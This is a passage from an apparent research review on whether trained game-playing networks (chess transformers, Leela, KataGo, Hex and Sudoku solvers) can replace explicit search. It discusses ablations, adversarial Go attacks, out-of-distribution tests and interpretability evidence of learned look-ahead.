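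To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. In Amos's notation, the network learns to approximate f(y; x), the quality of answer y in situation x, so the program still needs one step of enumeration at run time to compare the possible answers. But the 30 runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, and finding the highest of 30 values takes only five more rounds of pairwise comparison. The serial depth is therefore barely greater than that of one forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues call the program searchless because it never plays out the opponent's replies.

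The three networks trained on the full dataset had 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights. The two smaller networks had 8 layers, and the largest had 16. The smallest used vectors of 256 numbers, and the other two used vectors of 1,024. None could have done well on the test puzzles by memorizing positions, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

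### Results against people, programs and puzzles

The 270-million-weight network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. They suggest three possible reasons for the difference:

- People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games it was winning.
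- The two ratings come from largely separate groups of players, so they may not be comparable.
- Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The trouble with finishing games arose because many moves in a winning position fall into the top bin. The network can't tell a checkmate in three moves from one in five, so it may drift between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers fixed this with a small amount of search. When the network put its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed it, the program played whichever of them Stockfish preferred. The ratings are therefore not purely searchless, although Stockfish helped only in positions that were already won. (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* removed the need for this help by training its model to name the engine's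 preferred move as well.)

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. It points out that online ratings run well above ratings from face-to-face tournaments, and that no one has tested these networks in slow games, where people have time to calculate. So the 2895 rating shows that the network beats strong players in fast online games, but not that it has grandmaster strength more generally.

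Without search, the network found the entire solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, nearly matching AlphaZero's 95.6 percent with 400 search simulations per move. But in a tournament between the programs, AlphaZero with search finished 171 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73 percent against the network.

Puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength, so the tournament is a better measure of what search contributes. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a newer searchless network on puzzle solutions alone. This raised its score on new puzzles from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points. They attribute the drop to training on a fixed set of positions instead of the positions the network reaches in its own games.

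### What search still adds

The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of it, each with and without search. An Elo lead of D points means an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win.

| Comparison | Without search | With search | Gap | Expected score of the player that searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 | 412 | 91% |
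| Leela's value network, alone and with 400 simulations | 2418 | 2858 | 440 | 93% |
| AlphaZero's value network, alone and with 400 simulations | 1992 | 2470 | 478 | 94% |

The three gaps are similar even though the networks differ in design and training. In each case, the player that searches would easily win a match.

The first row also understates how far the transformer is behind Stockfish at its best. To produce the training data, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones, or about 1.5 seconds per position. When it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935. Choosing where to search therefore added 224 points, leaving the transformer 636 points behind Stockfish.

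Leela's and AlphaZero's networks learned to guide a search, so they might play better alone if they had trained to play alone. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training a newer Leela network for 2,000 more steps on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. A longer run might gain more, but so far training for search seems to explain little of the gap.

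Even one step of enumeration improves play. Leela's value network, which scores the position after each legal move, was 126 points stronger than its policy network, which picks a move in one forward pass. For AlphaZero, the difference was 215 points.

Most of the transformer's losses to programs were each caused by a single tactical blunder, which a slightly longer search might have prevented. In one game it took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop after the opponent advanced a pawn. In another it gave up a rook for a knight, a move it rated as good for itself and Stockfish rated as bad. By its next turn, the network's estimate agreed with Stockfish's. If the program had evaluated the position after its move and the opponent's reply, the network's existing evaluation would probably have been enough to avoid the mistake.

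*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the benefit of longer searches for a network with only 6.3 million weights. Its ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
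| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches account for half of the total gain. This fits the mixture view, in which a short search provides much of the benefit. But 100 searches still take far more than one forward pass, and they ran one at a time here, so each could depend on what the earlier ones found.

A better-trained network without search can match a weaker network that uses it. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess transformer that follows instructions about playing style, tested a rival model called ChessLFM. ChessLFM gained about 310 Elo points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. Without search, one version of CHSM8 was about even with ChessLFM using search, and two others were 50 to 70 points ahead.

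The strongest chess programs all still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 computer chess rating list with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. These ratings can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

### The depth ablation

In an ablation experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 32 while keeping the number of weights at about 9 million. They trained these networks on 1 million games instead of 10 million and tested them on 1,000 puzzles.

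| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The two shallowest networks did much worse than the others, so their extra width didn't make up for having fewer layers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth matters, but that the benefit levels off at about 16 layers.

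The experiment tested only a small increase in width, though. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the length of its vectors, so if the researchers had kept the total constant by adjusting only that length, the 2-layer network would have had vectors of 512 numbers, compared with 256 in the 8-layer one. (They also varied the relative size of the feed-forward networks.) Those who think depth is a real constraint expect the width needed to replace it to grow exponentially, at least on some problems, so a doubling is weak evidence about whether a very wide 2-layer network could play well.

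It is also odd that four layers did worse than two, since a 4-layer network should be able to do nearly everything a slightly wider 2-layer one can. A gap of 14 points on 1,000 puzzles is too large to be luck in the choice of puzzles, and agreement with Stockfish fell as well, so the 4-layer network probably trained badly. If so, the 2-layer result may also be partly due to poor training rather than too few serial steps.

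The differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers are too small to show that 16 is best. With 1,000 puzzles, a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The same paper also reports 8-layer networks, apparently with the same settings, that solved between 82 and 84 percent, so results for one design varied more than results across the three depths. The data support a plateau starting somewhere around 8 layers.

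### Why extra layers stopped helping

One explanation for the plateau is that heuristics suffice. If judging a chess position is mostly a matter of recognizing patterns, a network needs enough layers to combine the patterns, and after that it benefits more from additional weights and data. Results from two larger 8-layer networks, trained on 10 million games, support this explanation. The network with 9 million weights solved 88.9 percent of the full set of puzzles, and the one with 136 million weights solved 94.5 percent. Having only 8 layers therefore does not explain why the small networks stayed at around 80 percent.

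In the tournament, making the vectors four times as long raised the Elo rating from 2025 to 2259, and then doubling the number of layers raised it to 2299. The first change multiplied the number of weights by 15 and the second by two. Longer vectors added about 60 Elo points per doubling of the weights and extra layers about 40, so adding layers helped no more than lengthening the vectors.

Other measurements of the same networks give conflicting results for the change from 8 to 16 layers. The 16-layer network was 143 points stronger than the wide 8-layer one against programs on Lichess, but 79 points weaker in *CHSM8*, which rated both against Stockfish. Such inconsistent results would be unlikely if the extra eight layers gave the network a clearly longer look-ahead.

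But the largest network was still 412 points below its teacher, so there was plenty left to learn. The plateau therefore doesn't show that heuristics are good enough to replace search.

A second explanation is that more layers could support deeper look-ahead, but the network doesn't learn it in training. A standard transformer has to learn a separate copy of the same procedure for each step of a search, and Ruoss and colleagues' training doesn't explicitly require the network to represent the positions that might follow. If a network can learn to follow one line of play, it should have enough width to follow several in parallel, so its failure to improve with more layers would point to a problem with training or design. Saparov and colleagues similarly found that transformers with more than enough layers to search a graph often failed to learn the search.

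If this explanation is right, networks should benefit more from depth when they reuse their layers or learn to predict future positions. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) tries the second idea with DiffuSearch, a network that predicts future game states and uses them to choose its move. The paper reports that DiffuSearch solves difficult puzzles that require long-term planning. However, diffusion models usually refine their predictions over several rounds, which adds serial steps, so this is not a clean test of what a single forward pass can learn.

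A third possibility is that the plateau comes from holding the number of weights constant. Each added layer made the others narrower, and a 32-layer network would have vectors only half as long as those of an 8-layer one. The loss from reduced width could cancel out any benefit from depth. Adding layers without narrowing the network is a fairer comparison. The step from 136 to 270 million weights did this, but measurements of its effect on playing strength conflict.

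Another result from the same paper suggests that the small networks were limited by what they could learn from their data. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move to produce the training estimates, 500 milliseconds instead of 50, did not improve the network. It solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 84.0 percent before.

I think the evidence favors a combination of the first two explanations, that heuristics account for most of the networks' strength and that training doesn't reliably turn additional layers into additional look-ahead. The ablation doesn't show how well a network would play if training did this reliably.

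### Newer searchless networks

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It adapts its attention to the geometry of chess, so a rook's square, for example, can attend to the squares a rook's move away. The main network has 191 million weights and learned from games that Leela played against itself with search.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
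|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one forward pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, scoring every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' 270M network, scoring every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

With a single forward pass, Chessformer was rated 75 points higher than the older network while using about 1/56 of the computation. It has 15 layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers and is no deeper or wider than the older network, so the gain must come from its design and training.

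Part of the benefit may be that a good design needs fewer serial steps. A typical convolutional layer passes information only between neighboring squares, so a signal can take seven layers to cross the board from corner to corner. Attention can connect the two corners in a single layer. A convolutional Leela network of about the same size was 278 points weaker than Chessformer when each used one forward pass, although the two may also have differed in training.

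The improved heuristics also helped engines that search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in the full Leela engine with Chessformer, the engine gained more than 100 Elo points. Search therefore remained useful as the heuristics improved.

Miłosz and colleagues tested the same Chessformer network on forced checkmates of different lengths. They took the puzzles for mates in one to four moves from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of the network's internals. The network chose each move in one forward pass and had to get every move right.

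| Length of the mate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column estimates how often the network finds the right first move, which separates the difficulty of seeing further ahead from that of making more moves. The network solves 58.0 percent of mates in five. After the right first move, a mate in four remains, and the network solves 77.2 percent of those. Dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives an estimate of 75.2 percent for the first move. This assumes that the remaining positions are about as hard as puzzles of the same length in the set.

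The first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, as expected if limited depth restricts the network. But long forced mates are also rarer, so the network has probably trained on fewer of them. Accuracy also doesn't drop sharply at any particular length. Further training raised accuracy on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent with no added layers, so at least some of the failures weren't due to a lack of depth.

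The network's mistakes on ordinary puzzles give some support to the mixture view. Across 100,000 puzzles, it had to choose a move in 231,739 positions and chose wrongly in 6,840. In 71 percent of those, the correct move was its second choice. Its top two moves therefore included a correct one in about 99.1 percent of positions, and its top five did in 99.9 percent.

In the earlier example of a six-turn search that keeps two moves per turn, 99 percent accuracy at each turn preserved the best line 94 percent of the time. A network this good could safely drop most moves, at least in positions like these. Choosing among the remaining moves is harder. Miłosz and colleagues examined six positions where the network chose the wrong move until further training corrected it. In five of them, the original network's value estimates already favored the winning move over the one it played. One step of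 enumeration might have been enough, though six selected examples can't show how often this happens.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Results from chess networks show that more training can replace some search, but they don't measure how much training that takes. Jones measured this in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The largest network had 8 layers of 1,024 units. Jones then tested saved versions of the networks on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where each node is a position in the search tree.

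He found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play, with no loss of strength. The trade continued down to a search of a single node, which is just one evaluation by the network. To reduce the computation during play by a factor of N, training computation therefore has to grow by about

N^(1/log₁₀ 15) ≈ N^0.85

For a network of fixed size, cutting search from 512 nodes to one without losing playing strength takes about 200 times as much training. That is a lot of compute for a single game, but little per game for a program that will play millions.

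Jones had thought of computation during play as much "cheaper" than computation in training, so he was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions that might come up.

The result is good evidence that heuristics suffice, because a network with at most eight layers did work that would otherwise have taken a search many steps. But the exchange rate is for total computation, not serial depth, and Jones didn't measure how much of the search had to happen in sequence. The trained networks may also have done some look-ahead internally, in which case the rate already includes its benefits.

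The rate might get worse in harder games. If the number of layers limited what training could achieve, each further reduction in search would require a larger increase in training, until no amount was enough. Jones saw no such limit in 9×9 games, but that board is small enough for the program MoHex to play perfectly, and his best players were about as good. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes later work on Connect Four and Pentago, which found that playing strength grows with training computation in a similar way, but this doesn't establish that training and search trade off at the same rate in those games.

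Larger boards also require much more training. With a 64-node search during play, the training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time Jones added a row and a column to the board. If this continued, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as on a 9×9 board.

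## How amortized skill fares on unfamiliar problems

The chess and Hex networks mostly faced positions much like those they had trained on. Learned judgment works best on such positions because it depends on resemblance between new cases and old ones. Search depends less on resemblance, since a program given the rules can compute what each move leads to even in a position no one has seen. If learned heuristics fail on unfamiliar problems, they can't replace search where people would most want to know a model's limits, such as in plans nobody has tried before.

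A test can make a problem unfamiliar by keeping the rules but using states that never appeared in training, such as a chessboard with three white queens. It can also require longer solutions than any in training, or change the rules or the goal. Changing the goal is fair only if the network receives some information about the change.

A network could fail such a test because it lacked data or because it lacked depth. An experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed to separate these two causes.

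### A Sudoku solver that rarely searches

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026), a study of the Lattice Deduction Transformer, includes an experiment of this kind. The solver keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell of a Sudoku, and in each round a network crosses some out. When the network can't cross out any more, the solver guesses a digit for one cell and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it starts again. An exact checker tests every completed grid, so the solver gives either a correct answer or none.

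Komissarov's reimplementation kept reaching the same wrong grids, sometimes hundreds of times each. Komissarov therefore built CoLT, a version with a much better search, on the hypothesis that it would solve more puzzles. CoLT goes back to the last guess instead of starting over, remembers which completed grids were wrong, and uses a learned rule to choose which cell to guess.

CoLT trained on 1,020 puzzles, each a 6×6 grid with 20 of its 36 cells filled in. On 180 new puzzles of the same kind, a single forward pass narrowed every blank cell to the correct digit, so no search was needed.

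The harder test used 180 puzzles with only 14 clues, which require longer chains of deduction than the training puzzles. CoLT solved 137 of them, or 76.1 percent. The first pass had crossed out a digit that the solution needed in all 43 failures and in none of the 137 successes. Two more training runs showed the same pattern, with 49 and 38 failures. Such an error guarantees failure, because the program never restores a digit within an attempt and every new attempt begins with the same pass. No puzzle failed for a later reason, such as a bad guess or a lack of time, although the design allowed for such failures.

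The better search reduced the number of wrong completed grids from 74,864 to 50, but it solved the same 137 puzzles. Making the program more reluctant to cross out digits didn't help either. The network was confident in its mistakes, assigning a probability below 2 percent to the digits it wrongly removed.

This is weaker evidence against search than it seems. An ordinary solver, which makes every forced deduction and guesses only when stuck, needs a median of zero guesses on the same hard puzzles, so most of them require a chain of deductions but no search among alternatives. CoLT's forward pass also has a serial depth of 40 layers, because it runs four layers ten times. The experiment shows that one such pass can often do the deductions that the solver makes over many rounds.

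### Relabeling the digits

Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku produces an equally valid puzzle, but a network may treat the two versions differently. Komissarov suspected that the fatal deletions came from quirks the network had learned about particular digits. To test this, the program ran the network on eight random relabelings of each hard puzzle, translated the results back, and crossed out a digit only if all eight runs agreed. Accuracy rose from 76.1 to 100 percent without retraining, and the networks from the other two training runs also reached 100 percent. Running the network eight times on the original labeling prevented none of the 43 fatal deletions.

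The eight runs don't depend on each other, so they add width rather than depth. Only three of the 180 puzzles still had a fatal deletion in the first round, and the program recovered on those because it drew new relabelings each time.

A second experiment changed the training data instead. Komissarov trained networks of one design on the same full-size 9×9 puzzles with 25 clues, for the same number of steps. For some networks but not others, Komissarov randomly relabeled each puzzle every time it came up.

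| Training | Puzzles solved, of 180 (three runs) | Digits correct among cells settled in the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 0, 0 and 1 | 58–59% |
| Random relabeling | 174, 173 and 174 | 99.8–99.9% |

Each puzzle has 9! = 362,880 relabelings, so the second group saw far more variety. Without extra layers, the networks settled about 95 percent of the cells in one pass, so on these puzzles they had lacked training data, not depth. The result also reflects generalization, because no test solution matched a training solution under any symmetry of Sudoku. The 6×6 results can't show this, because only about fifty essentially different 6×6 grids exist and every test solution had an equivalent in the training set.

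The networks no longer solved problems in one pass on another task, which was to color the 40 points of a graph with three colors so that no two connected points match. Starting from a blank graph, the first pass settled only 1.4 percent of the points. Search now helped slightly, with backtracking solving 2.9 percentage points more graphs than restarting, averaged over three training runs. The best network solved 36 percent of the sparsest graphs, and networks trained on somewhat denser ones solved none, although an ordinary solver needs about a millisecond for a typical one.

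The difficulty is in what the network has to learn. Colors are interchangeable, so every point can take any color in some solution, and the program can't rule anything out until it makes a first choice. In Sudoku, the clues remove this ambiguity. In a small test on denser graphs, twelve times as much search raised accuracy from zero to 2 percent, while training on four times as many sample solutions per graph raised it to 15 percent.

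These networks are tiny, and the study needs independent replication. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and Komissarov did not check all of the code line by line. The comparison with the original solver is also unfair, because Komissarov's copy of that solver left out the relabeling used in the published version. This omission doesn't affect the comparisons within CoLT.

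### Chess with unfamiliar pieces

Chess positions with three white queens are rare because a player gets extra queens only by promoting pawns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed all such positions from the ChessBench dataset, along with positions where a player has two bishops on squares of the same color. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move in a single forward pass, without restricting its output to legal moves.

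The tests covered the excluded kinds of position and the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. The researchers also created extreme boards on which White has two to four rooks and up to 15 knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with excluded material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
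| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to new boards. It made only four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, and in each one it moved a piece that was shielding its own king.

Judging the quality of the network's moves is harder. A player with three queens may have many winning moves, and an opening position usually has several good ones, so a move that differs from Stockfish's first choice may be nearly as good. Puzzles avoid this problem because they normally have one good move at each turn. The network's success rate was 4.1 percentage points lower on unfamiliar puzzles than on familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance could almost explain that gap. On the boards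 crowded with knights, the network seems to have chosen moves no better than chance. Such a board has roughly 60 legal moves, so a random pick would match Stockfish's first choice about as often as the network did.

The loss is clearer in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished just behind level 3 in ordinary chess and just behind level 1 in Chess960. Relative to the average of its five opponents, its rating fell by about 240 Elo points from ordinary chess to Chess960. On Lichess, however, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

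The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It won 107 of 500 games against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports chess variants, and finished last. Its input contains only the board, with no indication that the goal had changed. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde either, even with search, because its goal is checkmate. Horde is therefore not a fair test of learned judgment against search.

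The network had the same number of layers throughout, and Chess960 uses the same piece movements as chess, so the drop in strength came from unfamiliar positions. A deeper network might have compensated by looking further ahead, but the study didn't vary depth. Its network also played far below the Lichess ratings that Ruoss and colleagues reported for a network of the same size, and a better-trained one might adapt better.

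### Ladders in Go

The ladder, a common tactic in Go, looks like a direct test of serial depth. One player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to escape, and the first player threatens again, until a staircase of stones runs diagonally across the board. Nearly every move is forced. The first player captures the whole chain at the edge unless a stone already in its path rescues it. Whether the first threat was a good move may therefore depend on a stone on the far side of the board, 30 or more moves away.

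Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that a superhuman Go program had trouble with ladders, which beginners learn from a few examples. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero for Go, and its prototype won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers collected 100 ladder positions from games on a Go server and tested the program on them throughout a training run of 20 million games. Its rate of mistakes fell and then rose again whenever the researchers reduced the size of the training updates. It still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped but did not eliminate them.

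In its account of the project, Facebook AI Research (2019) gives a reason why search helps so little. The tree search picks moves partly by probability, so the program follows a long line to the end only if it keeps choosing the right move. If it picks the correct continuation 95 percent of the time, it completes a 30-move ladder in about 21 percent of attempts (0.95³⁰). The lab also says that the network probably learns ladders by brute force, with each extra length requiring more training.

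Ladders have a parallel shortcut, since a player can often settle one by checking the diagonal for stones in the way, without imagining each move. The network probably had enough layers to use this shortcut but failed to learn it. It had 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each, and information needs 18 such layers to cross a 19×19 board. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize particular situations instead. They reported one error rate for ladders of all lengths and did not compare networks of different depths, so their data can't show whether a lack of depth caused the errors.

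KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, avoids much of the difficulty because ordinary code finds the stones that a ladder can capture and marks them in the network's input.

### Positions chosen to defeat a network

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 percent, and it often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

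| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search did help KataGo, but its network guides that search, as in AlphaZero. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to follow the line that ends in its capture. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move and gained nothing from searching more, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

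Other Go programs share the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations per move.

KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness with new training data. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker won steadily less often as training continued, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used a small search. All the networks in this comparison had 60 blocks, so the improvement came from the new training positions without added layers. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the repaired network when that network used 4,096 simulations.

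Later repairs also left KataGo vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a ring attack that won 65 percent of games against a KataGo network from December 2023, with KataGo again using 4,096 simulations per move. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training data. Another attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, beat a network from May 2024 in 56 percent of games, even though KataGo now used 65,536 simulations per move.

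These win rates show that a program can be far better than any human on familiar positions and still miss something an amateur would notice. They don't measure how often KataGo goes wrong in normal play, because an attacker looks for the worst case. Programs of this type also have trouble with some human-made problems. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), they have given no definitive answer to a notoriously difficult problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*.

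### Broader training and longer computation

A defender of heuristics can reply that broader training makes many unfamiliar problems familiar. Relabeling did this for Sudoku, and a better mix of training graphs did it in Saparov and colleagues' graph-search experiments. Few tasks may be entirely new to a model trained on a large share of everything people have written.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone knows which variations to add. Relabeling the digits in a Sudoku produces an exactly equivalent puzzle, and a program can generate these variations easily. Go has symmetries too, and KataGo by default averages its network's move choices over rotations and reflections of the board. But a rotated ring is still a ring, so this averaging doesn't protect against the attack, and each repair covered the rings that someone had already found.

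The defender's other reply is that search can't correct bad judgment when it relies on that same judgment. The Sudoku and Go results both support this. An independent source of truth does help. For example, Sudoku's exact checker made CoLT return no answer where it would otherwise have returned a wrong one. In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu argue for building such checks into neural solvers wherever checking takes little computation, because the networks break rules under distribution shift even when their reported confidence is high. Most long-term plans have no comparable checker.

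These results don't show that depth is unimportant, because the chess and Go studies didn't compare networks of different depths with the same training, and the clean Sudoku result comes from puzzles that are easy for an ordinary solver. *Equilibrium Reasoners* presents networks that repeat the same computation until their internal state settles on an answer. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of harder puzzles, accuracy rose from 2.6 percent for networks without such repetition to more than 99 percent for networks that ran the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers. The repeating networks settled within five rounds on easy cases but needed far more on the hardest.

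This is expected if depth matters, since the rules stay the same and the harder puzzles take more steps. The method also combines runs from several random starting points, which adds width, so depth may not account for the whole gain. Still, unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain why the hardest puzzles need many more rounds.

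## What trained networks compute within one forward pass

A good heuristic and a short search often pick the same move, so win rates and puzzle scores can't show how a network chose it. Interpretability researchers therefore study activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The most useful results on this question come from Leela's chess network, which picks a move in one pass through 15 layers, and from agents that play Sokoban, which can run their layers many times before they push a box.

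### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict which move a chess network will play on its next turn, the activations must contain that information in some form. But a powerful probe might work out the answer itself. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations describe the position but contain no knowledge of chess. A network may also contain information that doesn't affect its output.

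Activation patching tests whether a network's choice of move depends on a particular part of its computation. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered one with a different best move. They then rerun the original position, replacing one activation, such as the vector for a single square in a single layer, with its counterpart from the altered run. If the network's preference for the original move falls sharply, the choice depended on something in that vector. If the preference doesn't change, the vector may not have mattered, or another part of the network may have held the same information.

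The usual measure is the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move. Lowering the log odds by 1 reduces a probability of 50 percent to 27 percent.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies both tools to Leela's policy network, run without external search. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the second turn of the player who moves first.

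The researchers wanted positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 percent and a far smaller network gave each one 10 percent or less. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

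Jenner and colleagues made the altered positions by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They chose changes that drastically lowered Leela's evaluation of the correct move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that patching would isolate what Leela computes and the smaller network doesn't.

Leela has a separate vector for each square. Replacing the layer 10 vector for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Replacing its vector lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

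The important square changes across layers. In early layers it is the square that differs between the two positions, in the middle layers it is the landing square of the third move, and in the last layers it is the landing square of the first move. The network must therefore carry information from the later move to the earlier one, and a single attention head, L12H12, does part of this. Attention heads pass information between squares, and this network has 24 per layer. One number in L12H12 controls how much information the first move's square receives from the third move's square. Setting that number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

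Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the example, a "rook head" could give the network information about what a rook on h4 would attack. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

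Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's landing square. For each square y it computes the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y is the vector on square y, h_t is the vector on the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned tables of weights. The square with the highest score is the prediction. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

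These results are strong evidence that future moves affect the network's choice in the selected puzzles, but those puzzles make up only 2.5 percent of the original set, and the effects were generally much weaker in the others. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The study shows that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

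### How many moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square measurably affected the first move. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

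L12H12 was most active when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed and the player's next move is to a different square. This held whether the capture came at the start of the line or two moves later, so the network seems to use the same routine for this kind of tactic at several distances. L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighboring head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't.

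In several groups of puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the fifth or even the seventh move's square directly to the first move's square. A program that searched one move at a time would pass its results back in stages. An earlier example assumed that each move of look-ahead takes eight layers, in which case a 15-layer network couldn't look even two moves ahead. Leela evidently has a method that needs fewer layers, at least for familiar tactical patterns.

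### When heuristics overrule look-ahead

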